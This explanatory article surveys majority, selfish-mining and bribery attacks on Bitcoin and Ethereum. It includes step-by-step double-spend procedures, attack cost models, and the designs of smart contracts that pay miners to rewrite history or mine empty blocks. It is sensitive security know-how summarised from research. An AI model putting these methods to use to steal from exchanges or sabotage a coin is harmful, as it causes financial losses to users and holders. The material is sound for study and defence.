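# Bribery and collusion attacks on blockchain validators and miners

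## How a blockchain enforces its rules through many parties

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers share, with no bank or registrar in charge. Its rules (nobody can spend the same coin twice or spend a coin without its owner's signature) hold because many automated parties apply them and the system pays those parties for the work. Bribery and collusion attacks usually target these parties rather than the cryptography. The attacker may outbid them, pay them to deviate from the protocol, or get enough of them to act together that they can block, reorder or undo payments.

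Designers spread enforcement over many automated parties so that nobody can capture the system by capturing one institution. The main question about bribery and collusion attacks is whether this prevents capture or only moves the weak point to a market in bribes, the companies that run the machines, or the software the machines share.

The first blockchain was designed to prevent double spending. A digital coin is easy to copy, so somebody has to make sure that its owner does not pay two people with it. A central mint can do this, but the whole money system then depends on the company running the mint, as the pseudonymous Nakamoto pointed out in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*. Nakamoto proposed instead that every transaction be announced publicly and that the participants agree on a single order of transactions.

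Strangers need a way to count votes if they are to reach agreement. If each internet address had one vote, whoever collected the most addresses would control the result. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) calls the problem of one participant posing as many the sybil challenge. An open system therefore has to weight votes by something scarce and costly. Proof of work uses computing power, and proof of stake uses coins that the voter has locked up.

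### A payment under proof of work

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob in bitcoin. Her wallet software writes a message that transfers certain coins to Bob's public key, and signs it with a private key that only she holds. She broadcasts the message to the network's nodes, which are computers running software, called a client, that follows the protocol. Each node checks that the signature is valid and that Alice has not already spent the coins, then passes the message on.

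Miners gather pending transactions into a candidate block. The block includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous block, which links the blocks into a chain. The miner repeatedly changes a spare number in the block and hashes the result until the hash falls below a target value. There is no known shortcut, so a miner's chance of finishing first depends on its hash power, the computing power it puts into the search. Bitcoin's software adjusts the target so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes. The winner broadcasts the block and collects newly created coins plus the fees users attached to their transactions. Other nodes can check the work with a single hash. If the block is valid, miners accept it by building the next block on top of it.

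Sometimes two miners finish a block at nearly the same moment, and the chain forks into two valid branches. Each miner works on the branch it received first and keeps the other in reserve. The next block usually breaks the tie, because the rule is to follow the chain with the most work, known as the longest chain. Miners on the losing branch then switch to the winning one. This switch is called a reorganization, and it removes the losing branch's blocks from the chain, along with any transactions in them that the winning branch lacks.

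Alice could try to cause a reorganization on purpose. She pays Bob, and while he waits she secretly mines a branch in which the same coins go back to her. Nakamoto treated the race between her branch and the honest one as a gambler's ruin problem. Let p be the probability that honest miners find the next block and q the probability that the attacker does. If q is smaller than p, an attacker who is z blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (q/p)^z. An attacker with 30% of the hash power who is six blocks behind has about a 0.6% chance. If q equals or exceeds p, the probability is 1.

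Bob does not know how far behind Alice is, since she has been mining all the while that he has been waiting. Nakamoto therefore averaged over her likely progress, using a Poisson distribution with mean zq/p. To push the risk below 0.1%, Bob has to wait for this many blocks after the one that contains his payment:

| Attacker's share of hash power | Blocks to wait | Time at ten minutes a block |
|---|---|---|
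| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | just under 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | about 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | more than 2 days |

So settlement under proof of work is a matter of degree. Bob decides how much risk to accept, and the accuracy of his risk calculation depends on how well he estimates the hash power being used against him.

### A payment under proof of stake

Ethereum ran on proof of work until September 2022 and now uses validators to do the same job. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, a validator joins by depositing a stake of 32 ETH, the network's currency, into a contract on the chain. The validator earns ETH for doing its duties and can lose some or all of its stake for certain provable offences, a penalty called slashing.

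Alice signs her payment as before and adds a tip. Nodes check it and add it to their lists of pending transactions. She can also send it privately to a specialist who assembles blocks to profit from the order of their contents. Time is divided into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. For each slot, a pseudo-random draw picks one validator as proposer. That validator publishes a block, which includes Alice's payment if all goes well. A committee of about one thirty-second of the validators then votes on the head of the chain. Each vote is an attestation, a signed statement of which block the validator takes to be the head. Every validator attests once per epoch. If the chain forks, clients follow the branch with the greatest weight of attestations.

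So far this resembles Bitcoin, with signatures in place of hashing, but it also adds finality. The first block of each epoch is a checkpoint, and each attestation also contains a vote for a link between two checkpoints. When validators holding two thirds of all stake vote for the same link, the later checkpoint becomes "justified" and the earlier one, already justified in the previous round, becomes final. Alice's payment becomes final in two to three epochs, or roughly 13 to 19 minutes, when the network is healthy.

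An Ethereum checkpoint needs votes from two thirds of the stake to become final, so two conflicting checkpoints could both become final only if validators with at least one third of the stake voted for both. Their signatures would identify them. A third of the stake was about 14.6 million ETH at the end of September 2026, based on figures from the asset manager Bitwise reported in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). Bitcoin has no comparable moment at which a payment becomes final.

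Under proof of stake, Ethereum also has a complete list of its validators' public keys, whereas Bitcoin has no list of miners. Anyone can look up, at least 6.4 minutes ahead, which validators will propose and attest (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025, *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*). This makes it easier to hold validators to account, but it also shows a briber which validators to target and when.

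This timetable still applies. The last major upgrade of Ethereum's main network, Fusaka, was in December 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). Its successor, Glamsterdam, had no main network date in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

### What enforcement consists of

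A blockchain's rules have force only when its participants enforce them. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) states this directly: "None of the rules of Bitcoin are self-executing". Cryptography lets everyone detect a bad signature, but the rule against bad signatures works only if people ignore the transactions that carry them. Enforcement consists of four activities.

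Checking validity is the task shared by the most parties. Every full node, whether or not a miner or validator runs it, checks each new block and rejects it if it contains an invalid signature or spends a coin that has already been spent. *Part 2* of eth2book.info, an online Ethereum handbook, calls validators "horribly misnamed" because they vote and leave the validating to nodes.

The power to include transactions is much more concentrated, because one miner or proposer decides what goes into a given block. Leaving a transaction out breaks no validity rule, and deliberate omission is hard to prove. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes this problem in an older kind of distributed system, where a third party cannot easily tell whether a node failed to send a required message or was falsely accused. Similarly, a proposer who ignores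 Alice's payment can say that it never arrived.

Miners and validators exert their influence by choosing between branches. Kroll and colleagues asked why a selfish miner would follow the longest-chain rule. A miner's reward is worth something only if its block ends up on the branch that everyone else adopts, so if all the others follow the longest chain, a miner does best to follow it too. The same reasoning supports infinitely many other rules, as long as everyone shares them. In their account, miners settled on the longest chain because the first client used it. Since the incentive is to go along with the majority, if the majority switched to a different rule, the rest would follow.

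The last activity, recording proofs of guilt, happens only in proof of stake. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same slot, the two signatures prove the violation, and a proposer can include them in a block to trigger an automatic penalty. Punishment therefore depends on the same proposers who decide what else goes into blocks. Proof of work has no deposit to take, so a miner who builds a block that others ignore loses only the reward and the electricity used.

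### What a captured majority can and cannot do

An attacker that controls most of the hash power can censor payments by leaving them out of its own blocks and refusing to build on blocks that contain them. It can reorder payments because it decides the contents of every block that stays in the chain. It can also reverse recent payments by building a branch that overtakes the honest one.

Proof of stake has more thresholds than proof of work. An attacker with one third of the stake can stop finality by withholding votes. An attacker with more than half can make its own branch the heaviest, but finalizing that branch takes two thirds. If Ethereum goes more than four epochs without finality, it gradually drains the stake of validators outside the majority until the remaining validators again hold two thirds.

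No majority of either kind can forge Alice's signature. Nakamoto wrote that an attacker who outpaces the honest chain still cannot create coins from nothing or take money that was never his, because honest nodes will not accept a block containing an invalid transaction, no matter how much work went into it. He can, however, take back money he recently spent. A reorganization may also remove other people's payments, but the attacker cannot redirect their coins, because a replacement payment would need their keys.

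This protection covers only users who check blocks themselves. Nakamoto also described a lighter method, in which a user keeps only the block headers and assumes a transaction is valid if the chain has accepted it. An attacker with a majority of the mining power can fool such a user with invented transactions for as long as the majority lasts. Anyone who relies on somebody else's node can be fooled in the same way.

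Kroll and colleagues sound more pessimistic. They write that a cartel of miners can change any rule that consensus enforces, and that outsiders will probably have to follow. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their example is about which branch to mine on, where an independent miner who resists the cartel loses its rewards. A merchant whose own node rejects a forged payment loses nothing by rejecting it, unless everyone the merchant trades with has accepted the new rules.

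The protection also assumes that signatures stay hard to forge, because an attacker who could forge them would not need to bribe anyone. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, has warned that AI progress in mathematics could make it possible to attack the cryptography of Bitcoin and Ethereum, perhaps from 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security as Early* (2026). Ethereum aims to replace its current cryptography in mid-2028.

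### Who the parties are assumed to be

Nakamoto's guarantee holds as long as honest nodes have more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. It does not tell us who will be honest when dishonesty pays. Computer scientists had traditionally sorted the machines in a distributed system into correct and faulty ones, and Aiyer and colleagues found this too crude for systems whose machines belong to different owners. They were building a shared backup service, for users such as students in a dormitory, where everyone would like to store files on other people's disks and give up little of their own. Their model has three kinds of participant:

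- Byzantine participants may deviate in any way and for any reason. They may be broken or hacked, or may value harm to the system for its own sake.
- Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly, even when deviating would pay.
- Rational participants deviate if and only if this increases their net benefit.

The service was designed to survive if just under a third of its machines were Byzantine, even if all the others were rational. But the model assumed that the designer knows what rational participants want and that these participants do not collude. Aiyer and colleagues counted colluding machines as Byzantine. A bribe undermines the first assumption because it adds a payoff from outside the system that the designer did not account for.

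Soóki-Tóth and colleagues apply the model to Ethereum. A briber holds a fraction α of the stake, and a fraction β of the remaining stake belongs to rational validators, who accept any bribe that exceeds what they would earn from honest participation. The briber can control α + (1 − α)β of the votes. For example, a briber with 10% of the stake can control 55% of the votes if rational validators hold half of the rest. A briber with no stake needs β to exceed one half for a majority. β is hard to observe because a validator that has never received an offer behaves the same way whether it is altruistic or rational.

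A majority of hash power or stake can be captured in four ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. Control means a single party owns or operates enough hash power or stake to decide which branch wins. Bribery means an outsider pays miners or validators to deviate from the rules while they keep their own machines and coins. Collusion means miners or validators agree among themselves to deviate, with or without outside money. Correlation means they act alike without any agreement, for instance because they run the same client or obey the same court.

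Correlation is the easiest to overlook, because a large number of validators can mask it. A single Ethereum node can host thousands of validators, all of which share that node's view of the chain. The eth2book.info handbook therefore warns that 600,000 active validators would represent far fewer than 600,000 independent actors.

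## Majority attacks and what they cost

In a majority attack, a party or coalition controls enough hash power or stake to decide which chain wins. Under proof of work, the attacker needs more than half of the coin's hash power, but only while the attack lasts. It can buy machines, rent them, or use ones it already runs. The cost depends heavily on what the attacker stands to lose afterwards, and a renter may lose very little.

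### A double spend, step by step

Suppose Alice commands a majority of the hash power and Bob runs an exchange that trades the coin for dollars.

1. Alice deposits coins at the exchange, perhaps in many payments spread over several blocks. The deposits enter the public chain as usual.
2. Meanwhile she mines a private branch that starts from the last block before her deposits. On this branch the same coins go to another address of hers.
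3. Bob waits for his usual number of blocks, then lets Alice sell the coins and withdraw the dollars.
4. When she has the dollars and her branch is longer than the public one, she publishes it.
5. Nodes switch to her branch. The deposits disappear from the ledger, and Alice has both the dollars and the coins.

Alice can try the same attack with less than half of the hash power, but she then needs luck to succeed. If Bob waits for six blocks, Nakamoto's formula gives an attacker with 10% of the hash power about one chance in 4,000, and an attacker with 30% about a 13% chance. The 13% is higher than the 0.6% chance that an attacker with 30% has of catching up from six blocks behind, because it includes the blocks Alice mines while Bob waits.

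An attacker with a majority of the hash power is sure to succeed eventually, and luck only affects how long it takes. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculated the average length of an attack in which deposits and waiting period together span 12 blocks, or two hours. The attack takes about nine and a half hours with 51% of the hash power and a little over two hours with 60%. He suspects that the name "51% attack" has made people overestimate how long an attack would last and so how much it would cost.

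### Selfish mining below one half

A miner can also gain from breaking the protocol without holding a majority or reversing any payments. In selfish mining, which Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer described in 2013, a miner who finds a block keeps it secret and starts searching for the next one. The other miners keep building on the last public block. If the selfish miner gets two blocks ahead, it can wait until the others have almost caught up and then publish its longer chain, which replaces their blocks.

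A selfish miner sometimes loses its hidden block. But a large enough miner wastes more of its rivals' work than of its own, so its share of the rewards exceeds its share of the hash power. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) states that the strategy can be profitable for a miner with between a third and a half of the total hash power.

### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

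Attackers have used majorities to double-spend several smaller coins. Two of the best-known victims are Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin, and Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that kept proof of work. Budish compiled these figures from press reports:

| Coin and date | Longest reorganization | Approximate time undone | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 blocks | 4 hours | $18.6 million |
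| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 blocks | 30 minutes | $1.1 million |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 16 blocks | 3 hours | $72,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 blocks | 13 hours | $5.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 blocks | 15 hours | $1.7 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 blocks | 25 hours | unknown |

The 2018 theft from Bitcoin Gold equaled about three quarters of the coin's average daily transaction volume. Bitcoin Gold's developers responded by changing the mining algorithm, a deterrent of the same kind as other forks agreed outside the protocol, but attackers returned in 2020. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) notes that the reorganizations of January 2020 were about 15 blocks long, at a time when the exchange Binance required 12 blocks before allowing a withdrawal. Binance then raised its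 requirement to 20.

According to Badertscher, Lu and Zikas in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (CRYPTO 2021), the Ethereum Classic attackers of August 2020 rented their hash power. The evidence that Bitcoin Gold's attackers did the same is less direct. Moroz and colleagues think small coins have suffered attacks partly because so much suitable hash power is for rent on marketplaces such as NiceHash, which connects owners of mining machines with buyers. Badertscher and colleagues cite an estimate that a majority of Bitcoin Gold's hash power cost only a few hundred dollars an hour.

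As of 2024, Budish knew of no majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum, even though the potential gains were large. Moroz and colleagues list a single Bitcoin transaction from May 2019 that moved $1.37 billion for a fee of $107.

### Why Nakamoto expected a majority to mine honestly

Nakamoto had thought about a greedy miner with a majority. Such a miner, he argued, would have to choose between stealing back his payments and generating new coins. He ought to prefer the rules, which favour him "with more new coins than everyone else combined", to undermining the system and the value of his own wealth. Spelled out, and with one premise added that Nakamoto left unstated, the argument rests on four claims:

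- Attacking and earning new coins are alternatives.
- The attacker has a lasting stake in the coin.
- An attack lowers the coin's price.
- Mining equipment has no other use, so a fall in the price makes the equipment lose value too.

The first claim is wrong. Once Alice's branch wins, it is the official chain, so she earns the usual new coins and fees from its blocks on top of Bob's dollars.

An attacker that owns a warehouse full of machines and a large holding of coins has a lasting stake, while one that rents machines for an afternoon does not. Even an owner can shed the risk with a short position, a contract that pays out if the price falls. Moroz and colleagues point out that miners have legitimate reasons to hedge this way, but the bigger the short position, the stronger the incentive to attack. According to Budish, Bitcoin futures contracts worth about $24 billion were open on the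 major crypto exchanges in April 2024, so there was room for large bets.

The evidence on whether attacks lower a coin's price is mixed. Moroz and colleagues found that Bitcoin Gold fell after the 2018 attack but rose after the one in January 2020, while a smaller coin, Litecoin Cash, stayed roughly level after a series of attacks in 2019. In Budish's figures, the total value of Ethereum Classic's coins fell from $860 million on the day before the first attack of August 2020 to $760 million on the day before the third. An attacker who sold quickly would lose little from that 12% fall, which was spread over four weeks and two attacks. An attack on Bitcoin would get far more attention and might lower the price much more, but there has been no such attack to test this.

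Nakamoto expected people to mine on ordinary computers, which have many other uses, so his design did not satisfy the fourth claim. The claim became roughly true of Bitcoin after 2013, when specialized chips took over. These chips compute one hash function and are useless for almost anything else. They are also so efficient that, by Budish's estimate, all of Amazon's cloud computers would supply about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash power.

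Even specialized chips can mine a second coin if it uses the same hash function. Bitcoin Cash, another offshoot of Bitcoin, uses the same function as Bitcoin. In February 2020 the largest Bitcoin mining pool, a group of miners who combine their hash power, had about 16% of Bitcoin's total. Moroz and colleagues calculated that this was more than three times the hash power of the whole Bitcoin Cash network. The pool could have used its machines to attack Bitcoin Cash and then gone back to mining bitcoin.

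Nakamoto's argument therefore applies best to miners who own specialized machines, are unhedged, and mine the dominant coin for their hash function. The incentive it describes does little to deter attackers who rent mining power or to protect small coins.

### Security as a running cost

How much protection is left if the attacker loses nothing beyond the cost of running the machines? Budish derives the answer from two conditions.

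Let N be the honest hash power and c the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to find a block, including the rental cost of the equipment. Let R be the reward per block. Anyone may start or stop mining. If miners together spend less than R per block, mining is profitable and more of them join. If they spend more, some leave. In equilibrium, then,

Nc = R.

Now an outsider brings A times the honest hash power, where A is greater than 1, and runs it for t block-times. The attack costs A × t × Nc. It does not pay if this exceeds V, the largest prize an attack could win. Since Nc equals R, security requires

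R > V / (A × t).

In the example where deposits and the waiting period together span 12 blocks, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest hash power, or 59% of the new total. It lasts about 14 blocks and costs the equivalent of 20 block rewards. The reward for every block therefore has to be at least 5% of the largest prize, whether or not anybody is attacking.

To deter a $1 billion theft, Bitcoin would have to pay miners $50 million per block, or every ten minutes, which comes to about $2.6 trillion a year. Deterring a $40 billion theft would take $105 trillion a year, as much as the world produced in 2023. The reward averaged about $250,000 per block in the years before Budish wrote, which by the same arithmetic deters only thefts of less than $5 million.

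The cost of protection rises in proportion to the prize because a block reward buys protection only while the miners are running. Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door. An ordinary bank can also call the police, and police and courts can protect thousands of banks at once, mostly by threatening robbers with prison. Bitcoin has to keep more computing power running at all times than any attacker could bring. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, similarly complained in 2016 that under proof of work, "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio".

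The same equations apply to proof of stake, with the cost of locking up coins replacing the cost of mining, unless the protocol can confiscate the attacker's coins.

### Why specialized equipment helps

The numbers change completely if the attacker has to buy machines and the attack makes them worthless. It then loses the full price of the equipment as well as a few hours of running costs. If each unit of hash power takes equipment worth C, an outsider needs to spend at least N × C, and the condition for security becomes

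NC > V.

Budish put the value of Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $12.5 billion. That is roughly 2,500 times the $5 million that running costs alone can protect, and it may explain why nobody had attacked Bitcoin. The machines would become worthless before the coin's price fell to zero, because miners still have to pay for electricity. In Budish's model, where equipment makes up 40% of mining costs, a permanent 20% fall in rewards halves the value of the machines and a 40% fall wipes it out.

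An attacker who rents machines for a few hours avoids this loss, because the owners bear the fall in value. Owners who foresaw this would refuse to rent or would charge more, but one small owner's refusal does not stop an attack, so each may prefer to take the money. The amount of hash power for rent therefore matters. In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues found that NiceHash offered about 0.5% of Bitcoin's hash power. For Expanse, a small coin, it regularly offered 70 times the network's total. An attacker can also pay miners directly for their hash power, as the Qubic project did in its 2025 campaign against Monero.

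Specialized equipment protects against a majority attack only if the attack would ruin the coin. That collapse would also ruin honest miners and holders, and anyone with a large enough short position would profit from it. The prospect of collapse therefore deters attackers who want to steal but attracts those who want to destroy the coin. Budish concludes that this is a poor foundation for a financial system.

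The law may also help deter double-spending. Moroz and colleagues note that most exchanges ask for customers' legal identities and tax numbers, especially for large deposits and withdrawals. A customer who double-spent such an exchange could expect a lawsuit. If this is what keeps large transactions safe, Bitcoin depends partly on legal institutions that it was designed to do without.

### Attacks that cost nothing, or less

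Budish's main calculation includes the attacker's spending but not the block rewards it earns. Including those rewards can reduce the net cost to zero. Honest miners break even on their blocks, so an attacker with the same mining costs does too. The net cost is exactly zero only if mining difficulty stays constant during the attack and the coin's price does not fall. Budish considers these conditions unrealistic but useful as a benchmark.

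Moroz and colleagues put the frictions back. In their model the net cost of an attack is

(κ + Δ) × e × R,

where κ is the extra percentage the attacker pays because it rents so much at once, Δ is the fall in the coin's price, and e is the length of the attack in blocks. With a 10% premium, a 5% fall in price, 12 blocks and a reward of $250,000, the net cost is $450,000. Without the offsetting rewards the rental bill would be $3.3 million.

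Gans and Halaburda argue that the cost of a majority attack can even be negative. They consider a miner who already has just over half of the hash power and moves it all to a private branch. The miner finds as many blocks as before and earns as many new coins. But blocks on its branch come only about half as often as they did on the public chain, so about twice as many transactions compete for space in each one. The miner can pick those that pay the highest fees, so its income rises even if it steals nothing. A miner with somewhat less than half can do the same by adding outside machines, and in their model any miner can do it by renting hash power from its rivals. An outsider who brings only new machines cannot, because its branch grows faster than the old chain and the fees per block fall.

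The gain depends on full blocks and substantial fees. In February 2020, Bitcoin fees were between 0.5% and 2.5% of the value of the new coins in a block, according to Moroz and colleagues. At that level, doubling the fees would add at most about 2.5% to a miner's income, and a 3% fall in the coin's price would cancel it. Gans and Halaburda hold the price constant because they want to know what the protocol achieves on its own. Their result should matter more as miners come to depend on fees, since the number of new bitcoins per block halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024.

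Majority attacks may also be hard to spot. An attacker who wants only fees can work in short bursts and leave no double-spent payment behind. Honest miners keep losing blocks, and some give up, which increases the attacker's share of the mining power.

### Victims who counterattack

If hash power is cheap to rent, Bob can also rent it after Alice's branch wins and extend the original branch until it overtakes hers, restoring his deposit to the ledger. Earlier writers had mentioned this possibility but mostly dismissed it. Moroz and colleagues argue that the threat of this counterattack alone could prevent attacks.

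In a war-of-attrition model of the conflict, Alice and Bob take turns choosing whether to attack or quit. Each attack costs the same amount and lowers the value of the disputed coins, so eventually another round is not worth the cost. If Bob quits, he loses the coins and some of his reputation, because customers hear about it. Alice is anonymous, so she has no reputation to lose, and Bob is willing to continue for longer than she is. Alice can foresee that he will answer every attack she could profitably make, so she does best not to start.

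In the model, when each attack lowers the coins' value by the same fraction γ of the original, nobody attacks if Bob's loss of reputation is greater than γ times the value of the disputed payment. For a payment of $10,000 and a fall of 10% per attack, a reputational loss of more than $1,000 is enough to prevent attacks.

In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues observed eight reorganizations of Bitcoin Gold, involving about $120,000, that looked like three separate series of attacks and counterattacks. Two series each consisted of one attack and one counterattack, and the third had four moves. This suggests that victims can fight back, but it is weak evidence for deterrence, because no attack happens in the model's equilibrium.

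Budish accepts the game theory but objects that every large user would have to be ready to mount its own majority attack at a moment's notice. Moroz and colleagues agree that this is difficult, since the software must be prepared in advance and set to respond automatically. They add that an attacker who robs several exchanges at once has more at stake than any one of them and may outlast each victim unless the victims coordinate. Each exchange would also prefer that another paid for the counterattack.

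### Short-term attackers and longer waits

Badertscher and colleagues examined why an earlier mathematical model of Bitcoin implied that a miner never gains by double-spending, even though people were doing it. They traced the error to the model's time horizon. If honest mining is profitable and can go on for as long as the miner likes, the miner can match any gain from an attack by mining honestly for longer. Nakamoto's argument has a similar weakness because it fits a miner who plans to keep mining.

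In their revised model, rewards shrink over time until honest mining is no longer profitable, and a big enough prize then makes an attack the better choice. They illustrated this with figures for Ethereum Classic from February 2021, including a price of $3,000 for a mining machine. For somebody who planned to mine for only a week, and so had little reason to care about the coin's future, an attack lost money with bought machines but was profitable with rented ones. Over 40 weeks, buying was much better than renting.

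The proposed remedy is to wait longer before treating a payment as settled. A rational attacker will spend only a limited amount, so it can't hold a majority indefinitely. Once honest miners are back in the majority, the chain recovers. There is therefore a maximum number of blocks an attacker would find worth undoing, and users are safe if they wait for more blocks than that.

By Budish's figures, the reward needed per block falls from 5% of the prize to 0.57% if deposits and the waiting period together span a day instead of two hours, and to 0.09% if they span a week. Even with a week, deterring a $10 billion theft would cost $478 billion a year, more than the United States spends on police, prisons and courts. The right wait also depends on how much an attacker could gain, which Bob has to guess. The Ethereum Classic attack of 29 August 2020 undid more than a day of transactions. Longer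 waits shift part of the burden of security from the block reward to users, who have to put up with slower payments.

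## Bribing miners

In a bribery attack, Alice offers existing miners a little more than honest mining pays, so she does not need to buy a majority of the hash power or hope that enough of it is for rent. Like a renter, she has no future mining income to protect, so Nakamoto's argument for honest mining does not apply to her.

The bribe can be small, because a miner who works on Alice's branch still collects the usual block reward R if that branch wins. In the simplest case, she adds only a premium of εR per block, where ε is a small fraction, so a branch of k blocks costs her kεR. With a reward of $250,000, a premium of 2% and 12 blocks, that is $60,000. If the branch loses, all 12 rewards are worthless and somebody loses $3 million. Bribery schemes differ mainly in who bears this risk and how much the two sides have to trust each other.

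### Three ways to pay, and whale transactions

In 2016, the computer scientist Joseph Bonneau described three channels for bribing miners. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) builds on his work.

The simplest bribe is a direct payment, in bitcoin or dollars, for mining the blocks the attacker chooses. Online exchanges for mining power offered this at the time, usually for up to 3% more than the machines would otherwise earn. But a miner could take the money and not do the work, so both sides need to trust each other or an exchange. This need for trust also makes it hard for the attacker to stay anonymous.

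An attacker, Alice, can bribe miners by opening a mining pool that pays out more than it earns. Pools measure each member's work by "shares", which are near-misses in the search for a valid hash. If one share in a thousand is a full block, a pool that charges no fee pays a thousandth of the block reward per share. Alice pays 2% more, which no honest pool can match for long. She pays only for work she can verify, and members can check that she pays by submitting a few shares at a time. She also bears the risk, since she pays for shares even if her branch of the chain loses.

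The remaining channel puts the bribe on the blockchain. Alice moves a large sum between two of her own addresses on the public chain. On her private branch, she sends the same coins elsewhere, and from there to a series of outputs that anyone may claim, one for each new block. Miners who extend her branch can take the money, but it exists only if the branch wins, so the miners bear the risk. Standard mining software would ignore the branch, so miners would have to notice the offer and change their software to accept it.

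A whale transaction does much the same with a fee. Alice attaches an enormous fee to a transaction that is valid only on her branch, and repeats this block after block until the branch overtakes the public chain. The idea came from a real Bitcoin transaction whose sender paid a fee of 291 bitcoins, perhaps by mistake. *Pay To Win*, by Judmayer, Stifter and colleagues, estimates that one successful attack costs several hundred bitcoins. Miners receive the bribe in the currency under attack, so it may lose value.

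### Contracts that replace trust

A bribery contract holds the bribe and releases it on proof that the miner deviated as requested, so the briber and miner don't have to trust each other. Patrick McCorry, Alexander Hicks and Sarah Meiklejohn designed three such contracts in 2018 and summarize them in *Smart Contracts and Bribes* on the blog Bentham's Gaze.

One attack rewrites history on the same chain that hosts the bribe contract. Alice publishes a transaction that creates and funds the contract, and the first bribed miner must include it in a block at a set height. The contract checks the height and the state of other contracts on the new branch, then pays the miner who found the block. Later miners collect their bribes by calling the contract in their own blocks. Some rewrites would not look like theft to miners. For example, a software bug had locked more than 519,000 ether in wallets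 made by the company Parity, and the contract could have paid miners a share for unlocking them.

Another contract exploited the partial reward that Ethereum paid under proof of work for "uncles", valid blocks that had lost to a competing block. Bribed miners would deliberately produce uncles while Alice decided what went into the main chain, so Ethereum's rewards would cover part of the bribe. She needed more hash power than the remaining honest miners, and as little as 25% of the total could be enough. The attack no longer works because Ethereum has moved to proof of stake.

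The last contract pays in one currency for damaging another. It runs on Ethereum and rewards Bitcoin miners for mining empty blocks, which confirm no payments. Kroll and colleagues had named this kind of sabotage a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain, because the attacker profits from harming the coin rather than from taking anything. The contract can verify that a block is empty from its header alone. The header contains a hash that summarizes all the block's transactions, and in an empty block this equals the hash of the single transaction that pays the miner. Verification cost about $0.50 per Bitcoin block.

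Paying bribes in ether weakens the argument that miners would not damage their own income. Bitcoin's supporters usually respond by threatening to change the mining algorithm, which would make the miners' machines useless. Bentham's Gaze notes that this threat works only if no other valuable coin uses the current algorithm. The change could also move Bitcoin mining to graphics cards, which are much easier to rent.

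Judmayer and colleagues combined payment in another currency with a double spend, and built a working prototype that uses Ethereum to pay for an attack on Bitcoin. It works as follows:

1. Alice publishes an empty contract on Ethereum, so that miners can inspect it in advance. She pays Bob in bitcoin and waits while he counts his usual number of blocks.
2. Once Bob has handed over the goods, she loads the contract with templates for replacement Bitcoin blocks. They contain the same transactions as the originals, except that the coins meant for Bob go back to her. There is one more template than the number of blocks Bob waited for.
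3. A miner who accepts the offer searches for a valid hash for the first template and writes an Ethereum address into it. This address stops anyone else from copying the solution and claiming the money.
4. The contract checks that the hash is good enough and that the miner has changed only the permitted fields. Alice then completes the block and broadcasts it to the Bitcoin network.
5. If honest miners extend the public chain in the meantime, Alice adds more templates, up to the number her deposit can fund. After a further safety margin of blocks, the contract works out which branch is longer and pays.

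The contract does not check whether the transactions in a template are valid under Bitcoin's rules. Alice has a strong incentive to supply valid ones, and the miners get paid even if the transactions are invalid.

The contract pays each miner of an attack block the value of the ordinary Bitcoin reward in ether, whether or not the attack succeeds, plus a bonus if it does. If the attack succeeds, the contract also compensates the miners of the original blocks it displaced, who would otherwise have had a strong reason to fight it. Alice collects the bitcoin rewards on the winning branch, so with a six-block wait, a successful attack costs her roughly six block rewards plus the bonuses. If the attack fails, she loses a full reward for every attack block.

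Judmayer and colleagues calculate that this attack is about ten times cheaper than a whale attack, because miners who are sure to be paid do not charge extra for the risk of losing. Alice needs no hash power of her own, and Bob would have to watch every blockchain that could host such a contract. The calculation assumes that exchange rates are constant, that the set of miners is fixed, and that all of them learn of the offer as soon as the attack starts. The last assumption favors the attacker, who has to recruit a majority within hours.

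### Bribes worth less than one block

Reversing a payment requires persuading miners to abandon several blocks, but a mining pool that only wants to waste its rivals' work can gain from much smaller bribes. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel, 2025) studies pools that deviate only slightly. These petty-compliant pools normally publish their blocks at once and mine on the longest chain, but switch to a competing branch if the expected gain exceeds a threshold.

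In one attack, a pool pays others to orphan a rival's block, which means building around it so that it drops out of the chain. The bribe is smaller than a block reward, and unlike a selfish miner, the attacker never risks a block of its own. The attacker profits only after Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty, which happens every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks. Orphaned blocks make the network look slower than it is, so the difficulty is set lower than it otherwise would be. If an attacker with 20% of the hash power gets five of every 100 blocks orphaned, all of them its rivals', then after the adjustment it earns about 21 rewards in the time it used to earn 20. To be profitable, the bribes for those five blocks must total less than about one reward.

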